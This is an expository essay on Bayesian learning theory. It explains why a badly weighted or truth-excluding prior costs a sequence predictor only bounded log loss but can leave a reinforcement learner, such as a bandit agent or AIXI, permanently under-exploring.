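# Why a wrong prior harms reinforcement learners more than sequence predictors

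## What is a prior, and in what ways can it be wrong?

In Bayesian learning, a prior is the weights a learner gives its hypotheses about the world before seeing any data. When data arrive, the learner moves weight towards the hypotheses that gave those data a high probability and away from the rest. This procedure requires a prior, and choosing one usually involves some guesswork. The harm from a poor choice depends a good deal on what the learner does with its beliefs.

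A sequence predictor watches a stream of observations and assigns probabilities to the next one, but its predictions don't affect what comes next. A reinforcement learner, or agent, chooses actions and receives observations and rewards in response. It tries to collect as much reward as it can, and its actions partly determine what data it sees. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, similarly divides intelligence into passive learning and acting, and finds acting much harder. To compare how much a poor prior harms each kind of learner, we need a way to represent beliefs and a way to measure each learner's performance.

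### A learner that only watches

A hypothesis ν is a probability distribution over whole sequences of symbols x₁, x₂, x₃, and so on, such as the results of coin flips. It gives the probability ν(x) that the sequence begins with the finite string x. The symbols need not be independent. A hypothesis may describe a coin with a fixed bias, a seasonal process, or a rule that determines every symbol in advance.

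The learner has a countable list of hypotheses and gives each a weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to one. These weights are the prior. Averaging the hypotheses with the prior's weights produces a single distribution, the mixture:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over all hypotheses ν in the list.

In the reading that *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) offers, w(ν) is the learner's belief in ν, and ξ(x) is the learner's subjective probability for the data. After seeing x, the learner replaces the prior with the posterior:

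w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x).

A hypothesis therefore gains weight exactly when it gave the data a higher probability than the mixture did.

Suppose the list contains three coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and prior weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The mixture's first forecast for heads is 0.5. The first three flips then all come up heads. This run has probability 0.008, 0.125 and 0.512 under the three hypotheses, and 0.1925 under the mixture. By the formula, the posterior weights are about 0.01, 0.32 and 0.66, and the forecast for heads on the next flip rises to about 0.70.

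The usual score for such forecasts is log loss. Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025), in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*, set it out as a game in rounds: the forecaster names a probability for every possible symbol, sees which symbol comes, and pays the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that symbol. With logarithms to base 2, a forecaster that gave the outcome probability 0.5 pays one bit. A forecaster that gave it 0.99 pays almost nothing, and one that gave it 0.01 pays more than six and a half bits. (Developers of large language models minimise the same quantity, under the name of cross-entropy, when they train a model to predict the next token.)

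The probabilities forecast for each observed outcome multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so the total log loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the coin example, the mixture loses 2.38 bits on the three heads, while a forecaster who knew that the coin's probability of heads was 0.8 would have lost 0.97. The difference of 1.41 bits is the learner's extra loss on this run from not knowing that probability. The same subtraction works for any prior and any true distribution, and it gives a natural measure of how much a poor prior harms a predictor. Jia and colleagues instead subtract the total loss of whichever hypothesis in the class did best on the observed sequence. Their measure makes sense even when no hypothesis in the class is true.

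### A learner that acts

At each step, an agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward, a number that theorists usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment is a function that takes a history and the latest action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. A policy takes a history and returns an action, or probabilities over actions. The probability of a given history depends on both the environment and the policy.

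In Leike's setting, the environment's response may depend on the entire history, and the environment may contain traps, which are actions that do permanent harm. Textbook treatments often rule out both by assuming that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past, and that the agent can get back from any state to any other.

Because the interaction may go on forever, the sum of rewards may be infinite, and theorists deal with this by discounting later rewards. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the common geometric form. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from time t onwards is

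(1 − γ) · (r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …).

The factor in front keeps the return between 0 and 1. Discounting also gives the agent an effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry a negligible share of the total weight. If negligible means one per cent, the horizon is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 459 for γ = 0.99.

The value of a policy in an environment is its expected return there, given the history so far. An optimal policy for an environment has the highest possible value in it. Regret is the value of an optimal policy for the true environment minus the value of the policy the agent follows. An observer can compute a predictor's log loss from its forecasts and the data, but regret also depends on what a different policy would have collected, and the agent's history may contain no information about that.

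A Bayesian agent that does not know its environment gives prior weights to a list of possible environments and averages them into a mixture environment, as the predictor does with its hypotheses. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return in this mixture. Because the mixture depends on the agent's prior, that policy may not earn a high return in the agent's actual environment.

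*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates the set-up with a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. The version here uses two levers and invented numbers. The bird knows that one lever yields seeds with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but not which is which. Its prior gives weight 0.4 to the environment in which the left lever is better and 0.6 to the one in which the right lever is better. In the mixture, the right lever yields seeds with probability 0.54 and the left with 0.46. Stepping on either lever is equally informative, so the Bayes-optimal bird starts with the right one. If no seeds come, the posterior weight of "left is better" rises from 0.4 to 0.61, and the bird switches. Suppose the left lever is better. Then the optimal policy has value 0.7, a bird that always stepped on the right lever would have value 0.3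 and regret 0.4, and the Bayes-optimal bird has a value between 0.3 and 0.7.

In this example, the bird could learn the same thing from either lever, so it never had to give up reward for information. In general, a Bayes-optimal policy will sometimes give up reward now to learn something useful, but only when that seems worthwhile under its prior. Leike emphasizes that the policy does explore, because people often describe it as pure exploitation of what the agent already believes.

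The standard ideal case is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior over all computable environments that gives exponentially more weight to simpler ones (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). It is incomputable, but it has a reputation as a "theoretical gold standard" for a single agent in an unknown environment (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025).

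### Two faults

Suppose a coin lands heads four times in five, and a learner gives weight 0.999 to the hypothesis that the coin is fair and 0.001 to the true hypothesis. Its prior is badly weighted because it includes the true hypothesis but gives nearly all the weight to a misleading one. Calling such a prior wrong is slightly odd, since the weights are bad only relative to the world the learner turned out to be in. The learner has not asserted anything false, and its weights may even have been sensible given the evidence it had at the time.

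The other, more clear-cut fault is to give the truth no weight at all, and a prior with this fault is called a truth-excluding prior. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning when the truth is missing from the prior, describes a learner that assumes that coin flips are independent, with some fixed but unknown bias. The actual flips always alternate between heads and tails. No bias describes an alternating sequence, so however the learner redistributes its weights over the biases, it never gives any to the truth.

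Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis's weight by multiplying it by a ratio that depends on the evidence. A weight of 0.001 can grow if the ratio is large enough, but a weight of zero stays at zero. As Leike observes, a learner that starts a hypothesis at zero has in effect refuted it before looking at any evidence.

Theorists call the case realizable, or say that the prior has a grain of truth, when the prior gives the true environment any positive weight, however small. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the two terms as synonyms. The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, trace it to 1993 work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer on players who meet repeatedly and try to predict one another. The condition is hard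 to meet in that setting because each player's prior must give some weight to the strategies of opponents who are themselves reasoning about that player. The case is non-realizable when the prior gives the true environment no weight. Real learners are probably always in this case, since the world is too complex for any of them to hold an exact hypothesis about it.

The definition needs care when the hypotheses form a continuum. A learner that treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely gives probability zero to each exact bias, including the true one, but it has not ruled the true one out. Statisticians therefore ask whether the truth lies in the support of the prior, which roughly means that every neighbourhood of the truth has positive probability. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) points out that a true distribution inside the support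 will generally still have prior probability zero. Leike, and Kim and Lee, avoid this complication by working with countable lists of hypotheses, where the true hypothesis can itself have positive probability.

The literature has no agreed word for these faults. The most common is "misspecified", which many authors use only for priors or models that leave out the truth. He and Libgober (2025), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, apply it to economic agents who learn from data while excluding the process that generates the data. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) also uses it this way, and one of its examples is a learner who considers only coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 when the real bias is neither. In this narrow sense, the learner's prior is misspecified whether the true bias is 0.5 or 0.79, although in the second case the hypothesis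 of 0.8 is almost right.

Some authors use "misspecified" more broadly. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021), Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues assume that the environment is drawn from one distribution, as a news site's next new reader is drawn from a population, while the learner uses a different distribution as its prior. They call the prior misspecified whenever the two differ, even if it gives every possible reader some weight. They measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) uses the word in the same broad way. Someone who reads both literatures can easily mistake a theorem about a prior with slightly wrong probabilities for one about a prior that gives the truth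 no weight. "Wrong prior" is a safer general term, provided the writer says which fault is meant whenever it matters.

### Four cases

Either fault can afflict either kind of learner, and there is no reason to expect the consequences to be the same.

- If a predictor's prior gives the truth only a small weight, how much extra log loss does it pay over the whole sequence, and do its forecasts come to match the true probabilities?
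- If a predictor's prior leaves the truth out, does the predictor settle on the best hypothesis it has, and is that hypothesis any good?
- If an agent's prior gives the truth only a small weight, will the agent ever take the actions that would reveal the mistake, and how much reward does it lose if it does not?
- If an agent's prior leaves the truth out, where do its beliefs end up when they shape its actions and its actions shape the data, and can anyone still guarantee it a decent reward?

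## Why does a sequence predictor recover from a wrong prior?

A sequence predictor sees the same data whatever it forecasts. Even if its prior favors misleading hypotheses, it keeps receiving evidence against them, and Bayes' rule keeps moving weight to better ones. The predictor's total extra log loss is bounded for sequences of any length, and the bound depends only on the weight that the prior gave to the truth.

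### The price of a small weight

Let μ be the true distribution and w(μ) its prior weight. The mixture ξ is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of them is w(μ) · μ(x). So for every finite sequence x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x).

Theorists call this property dominance. Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w(μ)).

The predictor's total log loss on x therefore exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the truth from the start by at most ln(1/w(μ)). This is the whole proof, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, fits it on one line. (With natural logarithms the unit of loss is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.)

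The limit on the extra loss depends on the logarithm of the weight, so it stays small even for tiny weights. A predictor that gave the truth a weight of 0.01 loses at most 4.6 nats more than the informed forecaster. The limit is 13.8 nats for a weight of one in a million and 230 nats for a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Over a million observations, 230 nats averages 0.00023 nats per observation.

When the true hypothesis μ is deterministic, a similar argument limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the symbols are binary and the predictor always guesses the one it considers more probable. Whenever it guesses wrong, it gave the actual symbol a probability of at most one half, while μ gave it probability one, so the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) falls by at least half. The ratio starts at 1, never rises, and by dominance never drops below w(μ). The predictor can therefore guess wrong at most log₂(1/w(μ)) times, as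 Leike shows. If w(μ) is 0.01, it makes at most six mistakes in an infinite sequence.

### Ninety-nine to one

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8, but a predictor gives this hypothesis a weight of only 0.01 and gives the hypothesis that the coin is fair a weight of 0.99. The predictor's first forecast for heads is 0.503, far below the true probability.

Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and every tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In logarithms, a head adds 0.470 nats of evidence and a tail takes away 0.916. Heads come up four times in five, so the average gain is

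0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 ≈ 0.193 nats per flip.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the fair coin from the true one. In general, the divergence of ν from μ is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with ν when μ is true. The odds start at 99 to 1 against the true coin, which is ln 99 ≈ 4.60 nats below even. The log odds rise by 0.193 nats per flip on average, so they reach even after about 24 flips.

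Most of the extra loss comes from those early flips. The first forecast has an expected loss 0.189 nats higher than the true one. When the odds reach even, the forecast is 0.65 and the expected extra loss on the next flip is 0.054 nats. The two terms of the mixture are then equal, so ξ(x) is exactly 2 × 0.01 × μ(x), and the predictor's extra loss so far is ln 50 ≈ 3.91 nats. That total can rise by at most another 0.69 nats, however long the sequence continues. If 40 of the first 50 flips are heads, the odds reach 155 to 1 in favour of the truth, the forecast is 0.798, and the total extra loss is 4.599 nats, just under the ceiling of 4.605. An unlucky run of tails would delay the recovery but would not push the extra loss above the ceiling, because the informed forecaster also loses heavily on tails.

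The time needed to correct a prior grows slowly as the prior gets worse. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a hundred, the odds become even after about 24 coin flips. If it starts with a weight of one in a million, which is ten thousand times smaller, that takes about 72 flips, only three times as many.

A rival hypothesis that is close to the truth takes far longer to rule out. If the rival is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.79 instead of a fair coin, each flip provides about 0.0003 nats of evidence, and the odds take about 15,000 flips to become even. The extra loss is still at most 4.6 nats, because until then the predictor forecasts roughly 0.79 instead of the correct 0.80, which adds very little loss per flip. A predictor can stay wrong for a long time only about differences that barely affect the data it has to forecast.

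### From log loss to errors in the forecasts

Log loss is a slightly abstract measure, and one may prefer to know how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities. For binary sequences, two steps lead from one to the other. First, the expected total extra loss is the sum of the expected divergences at each round. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, the divergence between two binary forecasts is at least twice the square of the difference between them. Adding up over all rounds gives

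Σ E[(ξ(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))²] ≤ ½ · ln(1/w(μ)),

where the expectation is over sequences from the true distribution. For the 99-to-1 coin, the right-hand side is 2.3. The expected number of rounds in which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 is therefore at most 230, and since the sum is finite, the errors go to zero with probability one.

Ray Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind for a very broad prior, and Marcus Hutter later extended it to other mixtures. Solomonoff's prior covers every computable distribution, meaning every distribution whose probabilities a program can calculate. It gives a distribution ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. If the shortest program for the true distribution μ has k bits, then ln(1/w(μ)) is k · ln 2, and the sum of expected squared errors is at most about 0.35k plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov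 (2026) state the theorem in this form in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. For a thousand-bit program, the limit is about 347 plus the constant.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more formally on the universal machine that runs it, so the choice of machine affects the prior. The invariance theorem limits how much harm a bad choice can do. One universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of some fixed length, say c bits, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest program for any distribution by at most c bits. The prior weight of the true distribution then shrinks by a factor of at most 2^c, and the upper bound on the extra log loss rises by at most c · ln 2 nats. For a translator of 1,000 bits, that is at most about 693 nats.

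The constant c is the same for all distributions, but a bad choice of machine can make it arbitrarily large. Leike points out that this rules out any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines at once. The long-run guarantee still holds, however badly the machine is chosen.

The bounds also limit only the total error, so some of it may come very late. Solomonoff's predictor makes few mistakes in total on a computable sequence, but Leike notes that the probability it assigns to the correct next symbol approaches one more slowly than any computable function.

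### Merging of opinions

So far the forecasts have concerned only the next symbol. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a Bayesian's beliefs about the whole future can converge to the truth as well. Their condition is absolute continuity: any event to which ξ gives probability zero must also have probability zero under μ. In other words, the learner must not have ruled out anything that could really happen. If the condition holds, then with μ-probability one

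sup over all events A of |ξ(A | past) − μ(A | past)| → 0.

The supremum is again the total variation distance, and here it includes events that no finite amount of data can settle. Leike uses the example of a world in which all ravens are black. If a learner gives this world positive weight, its probability that every raven is black goes to one, even though it has seen only finitely many ravens at any time.

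Any positive weight satisfies the condition, whether it is 0.5 or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Dominance carries over from finite sequences to events, so ξ(A) ≥ w(μ) · μ(A), and if ξ(A) is zero then μ(A) must be zero too.

The ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) partly explains the convergence. Under the true distribution this ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present one. A martingale that never goes negative converges with probability one, and here dominance keeps the limit above zero. Each value of the ratio divided by the previous one therefore approaches one. This quotient is the learner's probability for the latest symbol divided by the true probability, so the two probabilities must come to agree.

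Absolute continuity is slightly weaker than dominance. Leike gives the example of a source that produces 1s with probability 2/3 until the first 0 appears, and then behaves like a fair coin. A learner that always predicts a fair coin does not dominate this source, because the probability it assigns to a run of 1s becomes an ever smaller fraction of the true probability as the run gets longer. But with probability one, a 0 eventually appears, and from then on the learner's predictions are exactly right.

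In 1994 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a weaker kind of merging, in which the learner's beliefs have to converge to the truth only for events within a fixed number of future rounds, however large that number is. This weaker kind suits priors over a continuum, such as one that treats every bias of a coin as equally likely. A learner with that prior follows Laplace's rule of succession, so after h heads in n flips it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. If the true probability of heads is 0.8, the forecast converges to 0.8, and the implied forecasts for the next ten or hundred flips also converge to the truth. But the prior gives each exact bias probability zero, so it also gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.8. Absolute continuity therefore fails, and the learner never merges with the truth in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, though for most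 purposes this hardly matters.

Laplace's rule has no fixed ceiling on its extra loss. It gives any particular sequence of n flips with h heads the probability 1/((n + 1) · C(n, h)), where C(n, h) is the number of such sequences. No bias gives the sequence a probability above 1/C(n, h). The extra loss compared with any bias is therefore at most ln(n + 1), which is 6.9 nats after a thousand flips and 13.8 after a million.

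For an agent, the same merging theorem covers only the histories that its own actions produce.

### When the truth is missing

The proof of dominance doesn't require μ to be true. The inequality holds for every hypothesis in the list and for every sequence, including sequences that none of the hypotheses describe. So a predictor whose prior excludes the truth still loses at most ln(1/w(ν)) more than any hypothesis ν in its list. Sterkenburg describes this as a change from reliability, which means converging to the truth, to optimality, which means doing about as well as any forecaster in a given pool. Reliability requires an assumption about how the world produces the data, but for log loss the mixture achieves optimality without one.

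The guarantee concerns total loss. Sterkenburg notes that the mixture may not converge to the right answers on a sequence even if some forecaster in the pool does. A more practical weakness is that the best forecaster in the pool may be poor, in which case matching it achieves little.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* compares a mild case and a bad one for Laplace's rule. The mild case is the alternating coin described earlier. The rule's forecast converges to 1/2, the best any fixed bias can do, so it gets the long-run frequency right but misses the pattern. Over the first thousand flips it loses about 696 nats, compared with 693 for assuming a fair coin. A predictor can do far better if its prior gives the right hypothesis even a tiny weight instead of none. If the prior had also given a weight of one in a million to the hypothesis that tails and heads alternate in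 this way, then by dominance the total loss on the same flips would have been at most 13.8 nats.

In the bad case the coin produces blocks of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After the first ten blocks there have been 341 heads and 682 tails, and Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of about 1/3. The next 1,024 flips are all heads. The forecast for heads stays below 1/2 for the first 341 of them and rises to about 2/3 by the end of the block. The next 2,048 flips are all tails, and the forecast falls back to about 1/3. These swings continue forever, and the forecast stays on the wrong side of 1/2 for longer in each successive block.

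The dominance guarantee still holds here. On the first 1,023 flips, the rule loses about 654 nats, while the best fixed bias, chosen with hindsight, would have lost 651. Both losses are large because a fixed bias is the wrong kind of hypothesis for this sequence. A forecaster that started at 1/2 and then always gave probability 0.99 to a repeat of the last flip would have lost about 52 nats on the same flips.

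Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can have a prior wide enough to cover every computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor considered no more likely than the other. The predictor then loses at least ln 2 nats in every round, so it does no better than if it gave each bit probability 1/2. Yet the sequence is simple to describe and computable, since a program can generate it by running the predictor and applying the same rule. Solomonoff's mixture covers all computable sequences only because it is incomputable.

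Still, a prior can sometimes leave out the truth without harm. For example, Solomonoff's prior leaves out a coin whose probability of heads is a number that no program can compute, but it includes coins with every rational bias, some of them arbitrarily close to the true bias. Leike shows that the average error of the forecasts over time goes to zero.

### Settling on the closest hypothesis

In 1966, Berk gave an early account of what happens to the posterior when every hypothesis is false, for independent observations from a fixed distribution and under rather strong restrictions on the hypotheses. As *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* summarises it, the posterior concentrates on whichever hypotheses in the support of the prior have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. The reason is the same as in the 99-to-1 example. When two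 hypotheses differ in divergence, each observation adds, on average, evidence for the closer one equal to the difference. Over a long run this evidence accumulates, and the posterior increasingly favours the closer hypothesis.

Forecasts can stay bad when two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the learner that considers only heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 gives them equal weight and watches a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by around 100, which makes the odds about 4¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. The learner will keep switching indefinitely between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other, so its forecast will rarely be anywhere near 1/2, even though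 the posterior has concentrated on the closest hypotheses, consistent with Berk's result.

Real data are seldom independent. Cosma Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating* extends the analysis to data with complicated dependence on the past. The main requirement is that, for each hypothesis, the log-likelihood ratio between the hypothesis and the truth, divided by the number of observations, converges to a limit. Well-behaved ergodic sources, whose long-run averages settle to fixed values, often meet this requirement. The limit defines a divergence rate for each hypothesis. Under some further conditions, the posterior probability of any set of hypotheses goes to zero unless the set contains hypotheses with rates arbitrarily close to the minimum.

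Shalizi's running example is a source that emits blocks of 1s of even length, separated by blocks of 0s of any length. Whether the current block of 1s can end depends on whether its length so far is even, and determining that may require looking back arbitrarily far. The learner's hypotheses are Markov chains, each of which predicts from a fixed number of previous symbols, so all of them are false. But chains with longer memories can approximate the source as closely as one likes.

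Of the two Laplace examples, only the alternating flips meet the main requirement. Their share of heads settles at 1/2, so each bias has a definite average loss per flip and the posterior can converge to the best one. With doubling blocks, the share of heads never settles, so no fixed bias stays best and the posterior has nothing to converge to.

Some of Shalizi's further conditions relate the prior to the source of the data. They limit the initial weight on hypotheses whose poor long-run performance takes a long time to become apparent. A positive weight on the truth was enough for convergence whatever the source, but when the prior excludes the truth, Shalizi found no way to guarantee convergence through conditions on the prior alone.

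### Good log loss, bad predictions

The closest hypothesis is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, and so the best log loss. A predictor that does well in log loss may still do badly by another measure of error. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found an example in the ordinary task of fitting a curve to points.

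The simplest experiment produces each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, the horizontal coordinate X is a random number between −1 and 1, and the vertical coordinate Y is noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The best curve is the flat line Y = 0. The learner considers polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere. About half the points have no noise, so this assumption is false and the prior excludes the truth. The prior does include the flat line with an intermediate noise level, which is both the closest hypothesis to the truth in divergence and the best for predicting Y in squared error. It gives substantial weight to the simplest model, which contains this hypothesis.

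With 100 data points, the learner fits a wiggly curve rather than the flat line one would expect, and its squared error is far worse than the flat line's. In the main experiments, which use many independent input variables instead of powers of a single one, the posterior moves towards increasingly complicated models as data accumulate. The points at (0, 0) cause the problem, even though they lie exactly on the right line. The learner performs very well when it trains only on the noisy points, for which its assumption is correct.

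Many wiggly curves pass close to (0, 0) and spread out elsewhere, so their average gives a forecast that is narrow near zero and broad away from it. This matches the true pattern of noise better than any single curve with constant noise does. The mixture therefore achieves a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. Bayes' rule gives the wiggly curves weight because they help reduce the mixture's log loss, but this increases the squared error. The dominance bound still holds, but it doesn't cover squared error, which is what the user of the regression cares about.

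Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make the learner update more cautiously by raising each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. An algorithm called SafeBayes chooses η from the data. In the polynomial example it chose about 0.4, and the overfitting largely disappeared. The evidence for the failure comes from simulations, though Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that something similar can happen in a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether real data sets behave like this needs further study. They consider ordinary Bayes fine for someone who only wants low log loss.

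### Learning half of a sequence

A prior can also exclude the true sequence but contain everything needed to predict part of it. For example, every even-numbered bit of a binary sequence might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. The even bits are easy to predict, but Solomonoff's prior excludes the sequence as a whole, so neither the ceiling on log loss nor the merging theorem applies. The comparison with other hypotheses helps little, because each of them must also predict the odd bits and may do so badly.

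The question also matters for practical tasks such as labelling images, where a program receives an image, then a label, then another image, and so on. The rule for the labels may be short even if nobody could write down a distribution for the images. For example, Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that it is easy to tell black-and-white films from colour ones, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be extremely complex.

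Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) showed in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that Solomonoff's predictor eventually agrees with any computable rule that predicts some bits, abstains on the others, and is right whenever it predicts. On the bits the rule covers, the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct bit goes to one, whatever the other bits are. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* considers a malicious case in which the even bits follow a rule and the odd bits spell out false warnings, in Morse code, that some coming even bit will be an exception. These warnings cannot fool the predictor in the long run.

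The theorem requires the predictor to rescale its probabilities for 0 and 1 to add up to one, by dividing each by their sum. They otherwise add up to less than one because some programs in Solomonoff's mixture print a few bits and then stop, and the remainder is in effect the probability that the sequence ends. Lattimore and colleagues prove that without rescaling, there are sequences of repeated bits on which the probability of the correct even bit keeps falling short of one by a fixed amount. This was surprising because rescaling had hardly mattered elsewhere in the theory.

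Their proof gave no rate of convergence and relied on an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov have now supplied rates. If a k-bit program can check the pattern, the sum of squared errors on the bits that the pattern fixes is finite, but their bound on it grows like k⁴ · 4^k. The corresponding bound was about 0.35k when the prior contained the whole truth. They don't know whether the exponential growth is real or an artifact of their method. For labelling rules that run within a fixed time limit, they obtain a much better bound, roughly k³ times a power of log k. They also show that for some patterns the sum of the unsquared errors has no bound, although it can grow very slowly.

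The rule may instead give only probabilities, for instance that each even bit is 1 with probability 0.7, whatever the odd bits do. Lattimore and colleagues left this case open. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) solves it for a modified predictor, again using dominance. It compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the odd ones. The two have identical losses on the odd bits, so any difference in total loss comes from the even bits. If the comparison hypothesis is in the predictor's list, dominance bounds that difference, and the forecasts for the even bits must converge to 0.7.

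Solomonoff's original list does not contain the comparison hypothesis, because no program can copy the predictor's incomputable forecasts. Kusum's version gives all programs access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that use the same device, and answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. Programs can then copy the predictor's forecasts, so the list includes the comparison hypothesis. The bound on the expected sum of squared errors is again proportional to the length of the rule's description. The argument extends to rules that give only a range for each probability, which connects it to Vanessa Kosoy's work on hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

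It is still unknown whether the forecasts of Solomonoff's ordinary predictor also converge. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* conjectures that they do, but states that a proof is likely to be hard.

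## Why can a learner that acts fail to find out that it is wrong?

A sequence predictor recovers from a poor prior because it keeps receiving evidence against its mistakes. An agent gets evidence only about the actions it takes, and its beliefs determine which actions those are. An agent that is too pessimistic about an action may never try it, and so never get the evidence that would correct its belief.

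### What carries over from prediction

Dominance still holds when the learner acts. Write e for the observations and rewards an agent has received so far, and a for the actions it has taken. Each environment ν gives a probability ν(e | a) of receiving e in response to a, and the mixture satisfies the same inequality as before:

ξ(e | a) ≥ w(μ) · μ(e | a).

The agent's total extra log loss in forecasting its own observations and rewards is therefore at most ln(1/w(μ)), whatever the agent does. Merging of opinions also holds on the histories that the agent's policy produces.

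In 2005 Marcus Hutter drew a consequence for rewards. Let V(π, ν) be the value of policy π in environment ν, given the history so far. If μ has positive weight, then for every policy π,

V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) → 0

on the histories that arise when the agent follows π in μ. Hutter proved that the expected difference goes to zero, and Leike strengthened this to convergence with probability one. The proof is short once merging is in place. The return always lies between 0 and 1, so two distributions over the future can disagree about its expected value by at most their total variation distance, and merging sends that distance to zero.

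This result, on-policy convergence, means that the agent eventually estimates correctly how much reward its own policy will bring. It doesn't guarantee this for policies the agent doesn't follow, because the agent never gets data to test the mixture's forecasts about untried actions. As Leike points out, another policy may be better in the true environment, but an agent that believes it is worse may not follow it and so never learn its value. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that acting on a universal prior makes AIXI explore too little and keep the bias of its prior indefinitely.

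### The coin as a choice

Suppose an agent faces a bandit problem in which it chooses between two options, called arms, in each round. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.6. The risky arm gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise nothing. The agent starts with the same beliefs about the risky arm as the predictor had about the 99-to-1 coin, with weight 0.99 on a reward probability of 0.5 and weight 0.01 on the true probability, 0.8. An agent that knew the true probability would always choose the risky arm and average 0.8 per round.

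By the agent's own lights, the risky arm pays 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.503 on average, so a first pull costs 0.097 in expected reward. The pull might still be worthwhile if it led the agent to discover a good arm. At best, a single pull would settle the question. With probability 0.01 the agent would then learn that the arm is good and gain 0.2 in every later round, which is an expected gain of 0.002 per round. If the present round counts 1 and the discount factor is γ, the later rounds have a total weight of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ). The expected gain is therefore at most

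0.002 · γ/(1 − γ),

and this is less than 0.097 whenever γ is below about 0.98.

A single pull provides very little information, so the agent needs to be more patient than that. At the break-even discount factor, it would be willing to pull the risky arm but would give up as soon as the odds that the arm was good fell below the initial 1 to 99. If the arm is bad, this trial lasts about 3.2 pulls on average, and the agent loses 0.1 per pull. If the arm is good, the agent has an even chance of never giving up, in which case it gains 0.2 in every round. Weighting the two cases by the prior gives a break-even discount factor of about 0.997.

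Below that value, the agent starts with the safe arm and receives 0.6. Both hypotheses about the risky arm predicted this reward with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves the weights at 0.99 and 0.01. With the same beliefs and the same choice in the next round, the agent pulls the safe arm again, and it loses 0.2 a round forever. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) gives a more general result. If one arm's payoff is known and the discounting is regular, the known arm stays optimal once it becomes optimal.

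The agent expects 0.6 and gets 0.6, as on-policy convergence requires. Its extra log loss is zero because it never observes anything that it could predict wrongly. The predictor with the same prior loses up to 4.6 nats and ends up with the right probabilities.

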